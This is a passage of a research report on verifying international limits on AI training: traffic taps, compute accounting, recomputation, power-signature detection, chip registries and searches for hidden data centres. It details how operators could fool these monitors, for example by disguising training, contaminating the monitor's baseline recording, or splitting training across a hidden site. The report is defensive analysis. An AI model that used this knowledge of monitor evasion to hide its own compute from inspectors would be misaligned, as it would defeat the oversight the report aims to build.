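A 50,000-byte report on a better training method would take less than a minute to send. Taps at the boundary are therefore much better at keeping a secret model inside than at stopping leaks of what AI researchers, human or artificial, discover there. The secret model could also do useful work without leaving the building.

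Scher and Thiergart suggest using the cables to limit what the chips can do, as well as to observe it. In their example, 128 chips have fast connections to one another but a very slow connection to everything else. That connection can carry text to and from customers, but it is too slow for the large updates that groups of chips normally exchange when they train a model together. Sending a trillion-byte update at a limit of 5 million bytes a second, for example, would take more than two days. Inspectors could enforce the limit without reading the company's code. The limit would become less effective if developers learned to train well with rare or heavily compressed updates, and Scher and Thiergart name progress in this kind of distributed training as one of the main difficulties for verification.

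Traffic between chips is harder to interpret than questions and answers. Baker and colleagues list as an unsolved problem how to use all the data that chips exchanged to show that they did only the declared job. Encryption could also prevent the verifier from using the copies a tap collects. Cankaya, in *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector*, reports that about 40 people discussed these issues at a workshop in Berkeley and mostly agreed on a minimum system. The operator would declare its workloads, and devices outside the chips would check them with the help of a small cluster that could send out very little data. The participants planned small demonstrations with parts already on sale. Cankaya describes the field as tiny and short of money and skilled people.

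### Adding up the work

Even if every declared job is genuine, a site may have had enough spare chip time to run an undeclared one. Compute accounting therefore compares the declared work with all the work the site could have done.

Suppose a company declares a single training run of 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP, on 10,000 chips over 90 days. Each chip can perform 10^15 operations a second. At 40 per cent of full speed, the site's total is:

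10,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 7,776,000 seconds ≈ 3.1 × 10^25 FLOP

That leaves about 0.6 × 10^25 FLOP unexplained. The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, and the unexplained computing is too little for a hidden run of that size. But if the chips could have worked at 50 per cent, the total rises to 3.9 × 10^25 and the unexplained part to 1.4 × 10^25, which is enough for such a run. To rule it out, inspectors would have to show that the chips averaged no more than about 45 per cent.

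The company could reply that its chips ran inefficiently. Its declared run amounts to 32 per cent of full speed, which is believable. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, reports that AI companies reached up to 40 per cent on very large training runs with H100s using 16-bit numbers, and that unreliable hardware lowers the figure significantly.

The number format may matter even more than the efficiency. SemiAnalysis calculates that 100,000 H100s using shorter, 8-bit numbers could perform about 6 × 10^26 operations in 100 days. At that rate, 10,000 chips could perform about 5.4 × 10^25 in 90 days, more than twice the declared run. An inspector who assumed 16-bit arithmetic would miss most of the spare capacity.

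A lower limit makes accounting even harder. The MIRI ceiling of 10^24 FLOP is 1.3 per cent of what these chips could do at full speed, so the accounts would have to be accurate to within about that margin.

Power meters could narrow the range, but the power a chip draws is its rate of work multiplied by the energy each operation takes, and a meter measures only the product. Imagine that a chip draws 600 watts:

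4 × 10^14 operations a second × 1.5 trillionths of a joule = 600 watts

5 × 10^14 operations a second × 1.2 trillionths of a joule = 600 watts

The first chip is running at 40 per cent of full speed and the second at 50, the same difference that determined the result in the earlier example.

Inspectors could learn the energy per operation by running the declared job again on the same equipment and measuring the energy it uses. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) cites earlier work by Kimpson, Baker and another colleague, which found that re-running declared work lets inspectors with a power meter set a much tighter limit on how much computing could be hidden. The repeat run could also show whether the company could have done better than 32 per cent.

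Baker and colleagues list working out how efficiently each kind of job can run, and how much power it should draw, among the open research problems. An operator might also bypass a meter or swap the equipment behind it, so Baker and colleagues want tamper-proof cases around the servers.

Another way to reduce spare capacity is to control the chips' memory. At the May workshop Baker outlined a scheme in which an operator proves that it has erased a machine's memory or answers challenges about its contents. For example, a verifier could fill the memory with random numbers and ask for them back. A machine that returned them all at once would have had no room for a hidden model. The test has to be fast, because the chips can't do useful work while their memory is full.

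### Recomputing a sample

In recomputation, the verifier re-runs part of a declared job on trusted machines and checks that the results match. During a training run, the company would save a copy of the model at regular intervals and give the verifier hashes of the copies, code and data. The verifier would choose some of the intervals at random only after receiving the hashes. For each chosen interval, a trusted cluster would load the copy saved at the start, repeat the training up to the next copy, and compare its result with that copy.

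The sample can be small, as it can when inspectors look for missing chips. If 1 per cent of the segments are false, the chance that 300 random ones include at least one false segment is:

1 − 0.99^300 ≈ 95 per cent

In a run of 100,000 segments, checking those 300 would take 0.3 per cent as much computing as the original run. But if only 1 segment in 10,000 is false, the same sample has a 3 per cent chance of including one. A short stretch of training on forbidden biological data could easily be that small. Baker and colleagues accept this limit. Their methods could check a rule about 90 per cent of a frontier model's training data, but not necessarily one about all of it.

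The 95 per cent figure also assumes that the verifier can recognise a false segment. Honest results do not always match, because computers round numbers as they add them, so adding them in a different order gives a slightly different total. The order can depend on the type of chip and on how many requests it is handling at once. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment that put the same input through one model 1,000 times, with no deliberate randomness, and got 80 different outputs.

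If 1 per cent of honest segments failed to match for such reasons, checking 300 of them would flag an honest company 95 per cent of the time, as often as it caught the cheat. To keep the chance of flagging an honest company below 1 per cent, no more than about 1 honest segment in 30,000 can fail to match.

### Telling noise from cheating

Karvonen and colleagues deal with this problem for models answering questions. A model writes one token (a word or part of one) at a time. It gives every possible next token a score, and the software adds random numbers to the scores and picks the token with the highest total. The company and the verifier agree on a seed, a starting value that makes both computers produce the same random numbers. The verifier then runs the question and the company's answer through a trusted copy of the model. Wherever the company's token differs from the trusted copy's choice,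 the verifier measures how close the two tokens' totals were.

Over 98 per cent of tokens matched exactly in tests. The rest usually had only two or three plausible alternatives, so a token that scored far below the best one was suspicious. The method could distinguish a model from a copy compressed to 4-bit numbers almost perfectly within 300 tokens, or a couple of paragraphs. A second version compares summaries of the model's internal activity and needed only two tokens. However, it does not verify how the company chose the words in the output, because a dishonest company could write any text and then calculate the matching activity.

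Checking an answer takes much less computing time than writing it did, because the trusted copy can process the whole text at once, often three to five times as fast as the original model wrote it. The verifier needs the model's weights, which a company would release only to a cluster that it trusted to keep them secret. Anyone can already make similar checks on models with public weights, and these are useful even without a treaty. For example, the versions of the Chinese model Kimi K2 that some companies offered were only 61 to 72 per cent similar to the original in how they used tools.

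Small changes were sometimes harder to detect. For one model, a slight increase in randomness was difficult to distinguish from the variation between honest runs when the company and the verifier used different chips. The main results concern compression, wrong settings and simulated faults. A company that wanted to deceive inspectors might instead train the model a little more to remove its refusals. That could leave most answers to ordinary questions unchanged, so the method would need to be tested against it.

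Cankaya (2026) tries to remove the noise altogether in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*. He found that widely used software gives repeatable results if the verifier knows enough about how the original computation ran. His program reproduced those results exactly across several types of Nvidia chip, without slowing the original system. Certain operations that finish in an unpredictable order remain an exception. Checking for an exact match makes cheating much harder. Chips usually process many requests together, so a company might slip an undeclared request in among the declared ones. The declared answers could still look right, but the extra request might alter their rounding errors, and a verifier who expected an exact match could notice.

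Training is harder to check because each step depends on all the steps before it. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) describes a system for checking fine-tuning. The software divides the model into blocks of layers, records the numbers that pass between blocks, and gives the customer hashes of them. The customer can later choose any block at any step and recompute it, which takes much less computation than repeating the whole step. Recomputing is needed to show that the record was true when the company made it, because a matching hash shows only that nobody has changed the record since.

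Some researchers want to replace the repeat calculation with a zero-knowledge proof, which shows mathematically that a computation was correct without revealing the model. These proofs have been too slow to be practical. For each token from a small model with 13 billion weights, one system needed 986 seconds to commit to the data and 803 seconds to prove the calculation, so an answer of 2,000 tokens would take more than 40 days. According to the workshop summary, researchers have been speeding up these proofs over the past two years, and real-time proofs for frontier models are increasingly plausible in the coming years. A verifier could also reduce the work by asking for proofs of only a few random tokens.

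Recomputation, exact or approximate, shows that declared inputs lead to declared results, but not that the chips did nothing else in the meantime, so it must be combined with compute accounting or taps. A determined cheat might also design code and data that give the right results whenever someone re-runs a sample but serve another purpose in the full run. Baker and colleagues know of no complete defence against this and call for tests that would detect it. Recomputation also needs trusted machines, and Scher and Thiergart call a computing facility that both sides trust "a tall order".

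### Recognising training from its power use

Some rules would let a site run finished models but not train new ones. An inspector might be able to check compliance without seeing any code or data, because training models and running them draw power in different patterns.

In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a sensor around the power supply of one Nvidia H200 chip and made 930 five-second recordings. The chip was training or running one of 17 language models, or doing one of 25 jobs unrelated to AI. Their software learned to recognise each type of work and was right 97 per cent of the time on models it had not been trained on. The moment when training adjusts the weights was particularly easy to recognise.

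They then disguised training in four ways, as a dishonest operator might, and tested the software on each disguise after training it on the other three. It caught at least 99 per cent of cases for three of the disguises. The fourth mixed in a light form of training that changes only a small number of weights, and detection fell to between 48 and 88 per cent, according to Kimpson. A second test, which looked for each adjustment of the weights, raised detection to at least 98 per cent. Another team, using readings from the chips themselves, caught only 43 per cent of cases of a similar disguise.

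Kimpson recorded the permitted work and had software flag anything that differed from it, rather than teaching the software what training looks like. A verifier using this method doesn't have to predict every way of disguising training. Kimpson recorded the current drawn by one H200 chip for 23.4 hours while it was idle, serving a small model or training one. The software flagged at least 99.9 per cent of the five-second periods that contained forbidden training, including training disguised in five ways. When he hid 188 short bursts of training among the permitted work, the software caught all of them, typically within three seconds.

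It also raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. That is very good for one chip, but at a site with 10,000 chips and a sensor on each, the same rate would mean:

10,000 ÷ 8.8 ≈ 1,100 false alarms an hour

Inspectors could ignore isolated alarms, since a large training run would set off many sensors together. They would then have to decide how many simultaneous alarms to act on, and a cheat could try to stay below that number. The false alarm rate is also uncertain, because less than half an hour of the permitted work in that test involved answering questions. Kimpson can say only that the rate during such work is probably below about six an hour per chip.

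### A monitor that fails quietly

The weak point of Kimpson's method is that the verifier has to record permitted work on the operator's chips. Part of that recording sets the level at which the monitor raises an alarm. When Kimpson added 90 seconds of training to the 28 minutes of recording used to set that level, the monitor missed the best-disguised training completely and raised no extra alarms to warn the verifier. It still flagged undisguised training almost every time, so a verifier who tested it with an obvious example would have thought it was working.

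An honest mistake can have a similar effect. When Kimpson left idle periods out of one part of the recording but kept them in the other, the monitor missed all 188 hidden bursts. In another trial, he used a few minutes of recordings from one day, and the monitor flagged 29 per cent of the same permitted work on other days. He recommends that verifiers watch the operator make the recordings, spread them over several sessions, and test the monitor with hidden work that closely resembles permitted work.

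An alarm does not prove that anyone trained a model. Kimpson's monitor flagged undeclared work unrelated to AI in almost all cases, and it also flagged a run that performed every step of training and then discarded the result. A power meter for a whole data centre can also give false alarms. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026), by Kimpson, Baker and Graham, tested three detection rules on simulated power records. Every rule classified five loads that involved no real training, such as requests arriving at regular intervals, as training in at least 97 per cent of cases. Two of the rules also missed about half the records of one form of real training, in which the chips don't work in step.

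A hostile operator could use such decoys to produce false alarms until inspectors stopped investigating them. Kimpson would make the operator declare every workload, so that any unexplained alarm warrants an investigation, whatever caused it. A site that serves many models to unpredictable customers would need a much longer list of recordings than his one small model did, and he has not tested the method under those conditions.

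### Two pilots

Amodo is combining several of these methods on one rack of H200s. Taps copy the traffic, and the system checks samples of it with the method of Karvonen and colleagues. The firm is also working on power analysis and memory wiping. It provided the chip and sensor for Kimpson's experiments, which produced the clearest published results from its equipment so far. Amodo's account of the rack describes the design but gives no detection rate, false alarm rate or cost.

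Lucid Computing has fitted measuring equipment to racks of H100 servers inside a working research cluster. The government-funded team that attacks this equipment decides what to test and publishes the results, including failures. That should make a good result more convincing than a company's test of its own product. Amodo's account includes no findings from the attacks.

Both pilots are useful because they combine methods that researchers have mostly studied separately. But a rack is a very small part of a data centre with 100,000 chips, where equipment constantly breaks and many jobs share the same cables. The results would be easier to judge if the teams running each pilot published how much computing an attacker could hide from the combined checks, and how often an honest operator set off an alarm.

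### Why the forecasts differ

Four studies have assessed whether this kind of checking is feasible, and they appear to disagree. One of them, *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), by Harack, Trager and colleagues in an Oxford-led team, concludes that states could not yet verify rules about computing in data centres but could after five years of serious effort.

| Study | Judgement | Assumptions behind it |
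|---|---|---|
| Scher and Thiergart, MIRI, November 2024 | Verifying many agreements is probably feasible even at short notice, though most methods need years of development | Inspectors with wide access can often stand in for missing technology |
| Baker and colleagues, RAND, July 2025 | States could eventually build several strong layers, but an operator could probably get round the technical ones until research advances | Covers only thousands of chips working for months |
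| Harack and colleagues, Oxford, 2025 | Not possible today, possible after five years of serious effort | Small sites matter, AI methods improve fast, and even secret uses need checking |
| Ansari, April 2026 | Cloud records and rough power monitoring could start now, but the methods that treaties need most are the least developed | Rates each method separately and takes the more cautious view where sources differ |

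Much of the difference comes from what each study counts as verification. Scher and Thiergart are the most hopeful about the near term because they include people who enter the building, count chips and install cameras, but they are no more confident than the others about the technology. They think recognising workloads from power use alone would be difficult against a government determined to cheat, and that an inspector who could temporarily read the operator's code would do better.

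The waiting times differ because the studies rely on different equipment. Ansari's longest estimate is for new chips, which aren't much use to a verifier until they replace the old ones. Harack and colleagues would put purpose-built devices into data centres and add one jointly trusted facility for private calculations, so their plan doesn't require a new generation of chips. Scher and Thiergart describe a secure processor that engineers could probably design and test in less than two years, then attach to existing chips. If these shorter estimates are right, an agreement should not depend on counters inside the chips.

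Ansari also considers the matter urgent because he thinks governments' opportunity to require new features from the few companies that make advanced chips may disappear in about the time it would take to develop those features. Devices added after the chips are made depend less on the manufacturers, but someone still has to know where the chips are.

The difficulty of verification also depends on which projects it must cover. Baker and colleagues aim to check only large projects. Harack and colleagues assume that developers will be able to train large models across many small data centres, which makes verification a much bigger task. The forecast by Harack and colleagues is therefore more encouraging than it looks, since an agreement limited to the largest sites should be easier to verify than the one they had in mind.

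The broad agreement among these four studies is weaker evidence than four independent opinions would be, because Brundage worked on both the RAND and Oxford reports and Scher worked on both the Oxford and MIRI reports. All four also predate the experiments on power use published since June. In April, Ansari knew of no published false alarm rate for detecting training from power use. By November, Kimpson had measured one for a single chip and a small model.

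None of this equipment is ready for a suspicious government to rely on when monitoring a working data centre. The MIRI draft would require operators to switch off any chips that inspectors cannot check. In the survey *Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A*, David (in Somerville) (2026), a self-described non-expert, thinks a treaty to pause training today would probably have to shut down whole data centres until better tools allowed operators to turn them on again. Shutting down first makes technical sense because a power meter can show that a rack of chips is off, even if it can't distinguish training from a good imitation.

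## Whether hidden computing can be found

Meters, network taps and repeat calculations work only at sites that inspectors know about, and visiting a declared data centre cannot prove that its owner has no others. Harack and colleagues suggest using the fact that computing power is finite. The more of the world's AI chips inspectors have accounted for, the fewer anyone can be hiding. Inspectors can also look for buildings that hold any missing chips, or for people who have worked in them.

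### Ten ways to look

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) lists ten methods, with a precedent for each and a way to evade it. The table combines the methods that could expose a hidden site with several that Baker and colleagues discuss.

| Method | What it could reveal | Precedent | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip production and sales records | How many chips exist and who bought them | Inspectors review records at plants that make toxic chemicals | Older chips sold before the checks began |
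| Customs and payment records | Unexplained imports or purchases | US officials check who ends up with exported arms | Shell companies and home-made chips |
| Chip registry and location checks | Chips that have left their declared site | The IAEA tracks nuclear material | Altered chips can report a false location |
| Electricity records | A large, steady load that nobody has explained | Economists compare China's reported growth with its energy use | Some factories look similar, and a site can generate its own power |
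| Satellite and aerial images | Cooling equipment and construction work | The IAEA checks states' declarations against satellite images | Underground or disguised buildings |
| Supplier records | Orders for specialised data-centre parts | Researchers already map data centres from builders' published documents | A supplier may not know where its parts end up |
| Design checks | Hidden rooms at a declared site | The IAEA compares nuclear plants with their plans | No information about other sites |
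| Whistleblowers | Any violation an insider knows about | The US securities regulator pays informants 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties | A small, loyal team |
| Staff interviews | Accounts that contradict one another | Inspectors question staff at nuclear plants and banks | Rehearsed lies |
| National intelligence | Violations by states that refuse to cooperate | The IAEA has often learned of violations from national agencies | Other states can't easily check the evidence |

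Baker and colleagues rely more on whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence than on satellite images, supplier records and design checks. They treat the last three as supplements because a determined state could evade them. But evading one method may expose the state to another. For example, a government that put its chips under the sea to avoid satellites might have to hire one of the few companies with experience of such work, and an employee there might reveal the project.

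### Following the chips

New chips are the easiest to track. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) note that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced processors, three companies make the fast memory they need, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced chip-printing machines. They consider a secret factory for frontier AI chips infeasible today. Officials could therefore count chips as they leave the known factories and track them to declared sites.

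The chips already sold are a bigger problem. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Of the other 4.5 million, it attributed 1.12 million to China and the rest to a mix of smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten, who use these figures, expect that further work could trace many of these chips, leaving about a million unaccounted for.

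That million chips is a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster. The same number could supply ten hidden sites with 100,000 chips each, though the figure doesn't show that anyone has built a hidden cluster. Knowing who owns a chip also doesn't establish which building it is in.

Export controls do little to help find hidden computing. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022, but smugglers can buy the chips through a third country. In April 2026 Ansari wrote that the controls themselves gave officials no way to detect such diversion or to verify who was using a chip after its sale.

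A registry would help if inspectors could check it. They could ask owners to produce randomly chosen chips. By the same 3N/k rule that applies at a single site, a 95 per cent chance of noticing a gap in a registry of 20.2 million would take:

10,000 missing chips: 3 × 20,200,000 ÷ 10,000 ≈ 6,100 checks

16 missing chips: 3 × 20,200,000 ÷ 16 ≈ 3.8 million checks

Koopmanschap and Barten argue that there is no particular cluster size at which chip tracking stops working, because officials track each chip individually. That may be true of continuous tracking, but spot checks have almost no chance of detecting very small clusters. One missing chip also proves little, since chips break and owners lose records, and inspectors would need to find a pattern of missing chips.

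Location checks could reduce the number of visits. The verifier sends a chip a coded challenge that only its secret key can answer, and times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply that takes 10 milliseconds must come from within:

300,000 km a second × 0.01 seconds ÷ 2 = 1,500 km

Timing a chip's replies could show that a chip registered in Texas is not in Asia, but it couldn't distinguish a declared site from a secret one nearby. A slow reply may mean that the chip is far away or only that the network is busy. Anyone who extracts the chip's key can answer from the right place while the chip is somewhere else. Harack and colleagues add that chips often fail, so a missing reply doesn't prove tampering, and that armed forces will not want others to know exactly where their chips are.

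If inspectors could bring every new chip under control, they would need to search for hidden sites only once, when the agreement began. Koopmanschap and Barten make this point in defence of tracking. It is also a strong reason to start a registry early, because each year without one adds to the stock of untracked chips that a cheat could use later.

### Looking for the building

Hidden chips still need electricity and cooling. Koopmanschap and Barten measure a site's size in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would match its computing power. A site of 10,000 H100-equivalents draws about 10 megawatts and typically has large cooling towers or chillers beside a building of about 2,000 square metres. In the United States, 43 per cent of commercial buildings larger than 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, but only 3 per cent of smaller ones do, so a 2,000-square-metre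 building with one would look unusual from above.

A site with 1,000 H100-equivalents has equipment that looks like what a hospital or supermarket has on its roof. A hundred H100-equivalents fit in a 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning. These differences match the results of a program that searches satellite images for data centres, which found every site above 10 megawatts in its test sample and missed all four below. Koopmanschap and Barten base their estimate of what satellites can find on this one analysis, and caution that intelligence agencies may do better.

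Wasil and colleagues are more hopeful about infrared cameras, because chips give off heat that is hard to mask. But they say an operator could bury the data centre or pump the heat into a large body of water, and they give no detection rates.

Electricity records have a similar limit. A steady 10-megawatt load stands out to a power company, but smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines also produce steady loads, and the United States alone has at least 137 large cryptocurrency mines. The records can give inspectors a list of places to investigate, but only if the host state hands them over or a spy obtains them. A state could also avoid the grid. Scher and Thiergart calculate that 100,000 H100 chips would draw about 130 megawatts, and point out that the reactors on some aircraft carriers can generate that much.

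Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026), in *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, studied an extreme case, data centers hidden underwater. They found that heat sensors would probably miss such a site unless the water was shallow and calm, and that listening devices would be only slightly better. Construction would be much harder to hide, because building a large pressure vessel takes the same skills as building a full-sized submarine, which only about 14 to 17 countries can do, and perhaps 20 to 30 ships in the world can lay the necessary power cables.

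Maintenance would be harder still. When Meta trained Llama 3 on 16,384 H100s, it had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or about one every three hours. If interruptions rise in proportion to the number of chips, a cluster of 100,000 would have one about every half hour, and nobody could walk in to make repairs. Teague and colleagues conclude that a cheater would be more likely to build underground or inside something that looks like a factory, but they did not estimate how well anyone could detect such sites.

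### How much outsiders have found

Epoch AI's search for data centres is the best public test of how much searchers can find without secret intelligence. Its researchers start with news reports, company announcements and databases, then look for the sites in satellite images. After *The New York Times* reported that Amazon had data centres in Mississippi, for example, they searched the area for freshly cleared land and spotted buildings like those at an Amazon site in Indiana.

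They then estimate each site's power from its cooling equipment. At a Google site in Omaha they counted seven cooling towers with two fans each and calculated a capacity of 210.5 megawatts, which almost exactly matched the figure in a permit. They think 80 per cent of their estimates of the power used by a site's computers are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

Epoch AI's *AI Data Centers* covered 75 sites in August 2026. By 3 December, according to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, the project had mapped an estimated 46 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity. The 90 per cent confidence range was 30 to 79 per cent, so the unmapped share is very uncertain.

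This figure could mislead in either direction. Epoch concentrates on large sites that opened in 2024 or later, and most of those it has mapped are in the United States, so an agency with more staff should find more. But most of the companies it tracks aren't hiding their sites. They announce their projects and file permits for backup generators, and a company trying to hide a site would try to avoid doing either.

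Even undisguised sites can be hard to identify from satellite images. Amazon's standard data centre can hold tens of thousands of AI chips but has no obvious cooling fans outside. Epoch also says that many sites below 100 megawatts could add up to a significant amount of computing, and that it often can't tell who is using a site it has found. Satellite images are therefore a good check on declarations about large campuses, but finding no secret sites in them would be weak evidence that a country had none.

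### Someone who knows

A hidden AI project also needs people to build the site, install the chips and train the model. Baker and colleagues counted 287 named contributors to GPT-4, 529 to Llama 3 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini, without most of the construction and maintenance staff. Suppose that each person in a secret project has a 1 per cent chance a year of telling an inspector or a spy. If their decisions are independent, the chance that at least one does so within a year is:

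300 people: 1 − 0.99^300 ≈ 95 per cent

30 people: 1 − 0.99^30 ≈ 26 per cent

In practice, staff members' decisions about whether to talk are not independent. A government could choose loyal staff, watch them and threaten their families, which would make all of them less likely to talk. Baker and colleagues also expect AI to reduce the number of engineers a project needs. If a team of 30 can do what once took 300, the best method for finding hidden sites becomes much weaker just as AI becomes more dangerous.

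Inspectors can make it easier for people to report hidden computing. Wasil et al. and Baker et al. both suggest regular in-person meetings, because a state could block a telephone line. They also recommend rewards for whistleblowers. In 2016, three whistleblowers revealed that the bank Merrill Lynch had misused customers' money, which led to a $415 million settlement and $83 million in awards for the whistleblowers. An engineer in a secret military project would face much greater danger than a banker, and might have no safe way to collect a reward.

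AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* gives an optimistic account of inspectors who work alongside staff and question them. It compares an unapproved training run to a plane trying to take off unnoticed by an air-traffic controller. The comparison works only for known data centres, since a controller watches a known runway. Staff at a known data centre might still help to expose a secret site if their centre had lent it chips or colleagues.

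Intelligence agencies don't need the suspected state's permission, which makes them the most important resource against a hostile state. But few countries have strong ones. Baker and colleagues suggest that other members of a treaty could rely on the United States and China to watch each other. This depends on each wanting to expose the other, so it would fail if they agreed to overlook each other's violations. It would also fail if a true accusation looked like propaganda because the accuser wouldn't reveal its source.

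### Training in many places

A cheat might avoid building a large site by spreading the work over many small ones, but moving the training updates between them is difficult. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* explains why the institute's draft agreement uses a connection speed of 25 gigabits a second as a dividing line. The aim was to stop people from joining unmonitored clusters together while not catching ordinary users by accident. That speed is slower than the links between AI chips, but faster than almost any internet connection outside a data centre.

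Sending a trillion-byte update takes about five minutes at 25 gigabits a second and more than two hours at one gigabit. Such delays are impractical if the sites must exchange updates every few seconds, but not if they can work separately for a day. A cheater would need 625 clusters of 16 H100s to reach a total of 10,000. Satellites would be little use for finding such a network, but building it would take many purchases and accomplices, so Baker and colleagues think chip tracking and whistleblowers could still expose it.

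Reinforcement learning may need a much smaller hidden site. Most of the computing goes into the model's attempts at tasks, which look like ordinary use of a finished model. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* describes how a developer could run these attempts on declared chips, using 95 per cent of its computing, and secretly use the other 5 per cent to calculate the resulting adjustments to the model's weights. A developer with 95,000 declared chips would need to hide only 5,000 more.

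The proposed checks would make it harder to split training between a declared site and a hidden one, because the developer would have to move results out of the declared site and new weights back in. Inspectors who knew exactly which model was running would notice if it kept changing. Checks at declared sites could therefore help expose a hidden one, although a rule that only distinguished training from use might miss the scheme.

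### A limit that has to fall

Even a perfect search for large training runs would become less useful as developers learned to train equally capable models with less computing. Baker and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Ho and colleagues, who estimated that the computing needed for a given level of performance in language models had halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of five to 14 months. The data ended in 2023, so the current rate may be different.

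Take Belfield's threshold of 10^26 FLOP. To cover the same ability after three years, at a halving every eight months, it would have to fall to:

10^26 ÷ 2^(36 ÷ 8) ≈ 10^26 ÷ 23 ≈ 4.4 × 10^24 FLOP

Depending on the halving time, the new threshold is between 7 × 10^23 and 1.7 × 10^25 operations. With chips running at 40 per cent of 10^15 operations a second, a hidden site with 1,000 H100s would need about eight years to reach the original threshold, but only about four months to reach the central estimate of the new one. The 16 undeclared H100s would now need two years to reach the MIRI ban. Three years later, they could train a model of the same ability in about a month.

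More efficient chips make hidden computing harder to find. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that the work chips can do with the same power grows about 1.6 times each year. After three years, a site with new chips could do roughly four times as much training without using more electricity or cooling.

Governments could lower the threshold each year, but many more companies would then face inspection, and inspectors would have to search for ever smaller sites. The MIRI draft would instead ban research into better methods. Baker and colleagues think it is probably impossible to stop a particular ability from spreading forever. They see verification as a way to monitor the most advanced AI and give societies time to prepare defences before an ability spreads.

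### Models already in circulation

A hidden site can download a model whose weights are public and improve it or run it, rather than train one from scratch. Ansari counts fine-tuning and distillation (training one model on another's answers) among the ways around a training threshold.

At the rate the MIRI drafters assume, 16 H100s could perform the 10^23 FLOP allowed for further training in about ten weeks, and a site slightly larger than the legal limit could exceed that amount sooner. Running the model requires no training, so a site could break a rule on use without approaching a training threshold.

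Chip tracking still limits how many copies of a model a cheat can run at once, which matters if the danger comes from thousands of AI agents working together. It helps much less if a single copy can do serious harm. A government worried about models that are already public would have to rely on defences against what those models can do.

### What size of site could escape

The table gives rough judgements based mainly on Koopmanschap and Barten. The training figures assume chips running at 40 per cent of 10^15 operations a second.

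| H100-equivalents | Approximate power | Training in 100 days | If nobody hides the site | If a state hides it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100–150 megawatts | 3.5 × 10^26 FLOP | Almost certainly found | Probably found, but not certain |
| 10,000 | 10 megawatts | 3.5 × 10^25 FLOP | Probably found | Could well escape |
| 1,000 | 1 megawatt | 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP | Often missed | Probably not found |
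| 100 | 0.1 megawatts | 3.5 × 10^23 FLOP | Probably not found | Almost certainly not found |

The last column is the least certain, because nobody has published a realistic test in which one team hid a data centre and another searched for it. Wasil and colleagues recommend exercises in which one team plans how to evade inspectors and another plans how to detect the evasion. An exercise with real buildings would be more convincing than one on paper.

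A hidden site with 1,000 H100s could pass the MIRI agreement's training ceiling in about a month and would probably escape detection. The ceiling is so low that one such violation might only produce something like DeepSeek-V3, but better training methods would remove that margin of safety. Scher and colleagues can't accept even one failure, so their plan depends on getting nearly all existing chips into declared sites at the start.

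Belfield's threshold is easier to defend for now. A hidden site with 10,000 H100s would need more than nine months to reach 10^26 FLOP, which gives a spy or an unhappy employee time to act. Raising the threshold as the frontier advances, as he expected, would keep the search manageable, but it would also give up control of any dangerous ability that came to require less compute than the threshold.

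Under the certification plan, national regulators would have an advantage over foreign inspectors, because they can demand electricity, customs and tax records at home. They could probably catch a company that was hiding a site from its own government, but they would be no help if the government was hiding it.

People who want to build verification tools before a treaty could start with an international chip registry, because it needs less new technology than most of the equipment for declared sites.

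Kozyulin claims that verifying a comprehensive ban is almost impossible. That looks right for small sites but too pessimistic for the largest ones. If dangerous training still takes 100,000 chips, inspectors backed by good intelligence would have a reasonable chance of finding a secret project. If it takes 1,000, they would have to search so many ordinary buildings that their agency would begin to resemble the global surveillance regime that Altman and his co-authors warned about in 2023.

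## Whether inspectors can check without taking secrets

Testing a model, re-running its training and searching for hidden chips all bring outsiders close to things that companies and armed forces guard. A nuclear inspector cannot walk out with a reactor, but a trillion one-byte weights can cross a 100-gigabit cable in:

10^12 bytes × 8 ÷ 10^11 bits a second = 80 seconds

Copying test questions and most code would take less than a second. An inspector might not need to copy anything, because a better training method may fit in a few sentences that they could remember.

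Inspectors also need to keep their tests secret. A developer that sees the questions can train its next model on them. A test of whether a model can help make a pathogen needs correct answers for grading, and those answers would be useful to someone trying to make one. The UN Scientific Advisory Board warns that even a site's location or computing capacity could reveal other strategic information.

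Most of the proposed remedies follow a principle that Amodo calls structured transparency. The parties agree on a short list of claims, and outsiders get what they need to check those claims while the weights, customer data and test sets stay hidden.

### Locked rooms and covered equipment

The simplest remedy is to have inspectors read the files on the company's own computer in a guarded room. They leave their phones outside, and staff check their notes at the door. Brundage and colleagues suggest that an AI model could summarise any material too sensitive to show even there. But if the company supplies the model, the company could train it to leave things out, and if the inspectors supply it, someone has to make sure that it retains none of the material.

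The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, has similar rules, known as managed access. When inspectors visit a suspected site at another state's request, the host may remove papers, cover equipment and log off computers. It may limit sample analysis to checking for chemicals listed in the treaty, which keeps other formulas secret. It may let inspectors pick some rooms at random instead of seeing them all. A host that holds something back must make every reasonable effort to satisfy the inspectors in another way.

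The convention's inspectors have made thousands of routine visits to chemical plants, so companies can evidently tolerate outsiders on site. But no state is known to have requested a challenge inspection, the kind that negotiators designed these rules for, and governments have only rehearsed them. The host can also take up to 108 hours after the inspectors arrive in the country to let them into the site. It may be hard to remove every trace of a chemical in that time, but a developer could delete a model in seconds. Covering equipment is also less useful in a data centre, because the evidence is in the data rather than in how the racks look.

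### Tests that neither side can read

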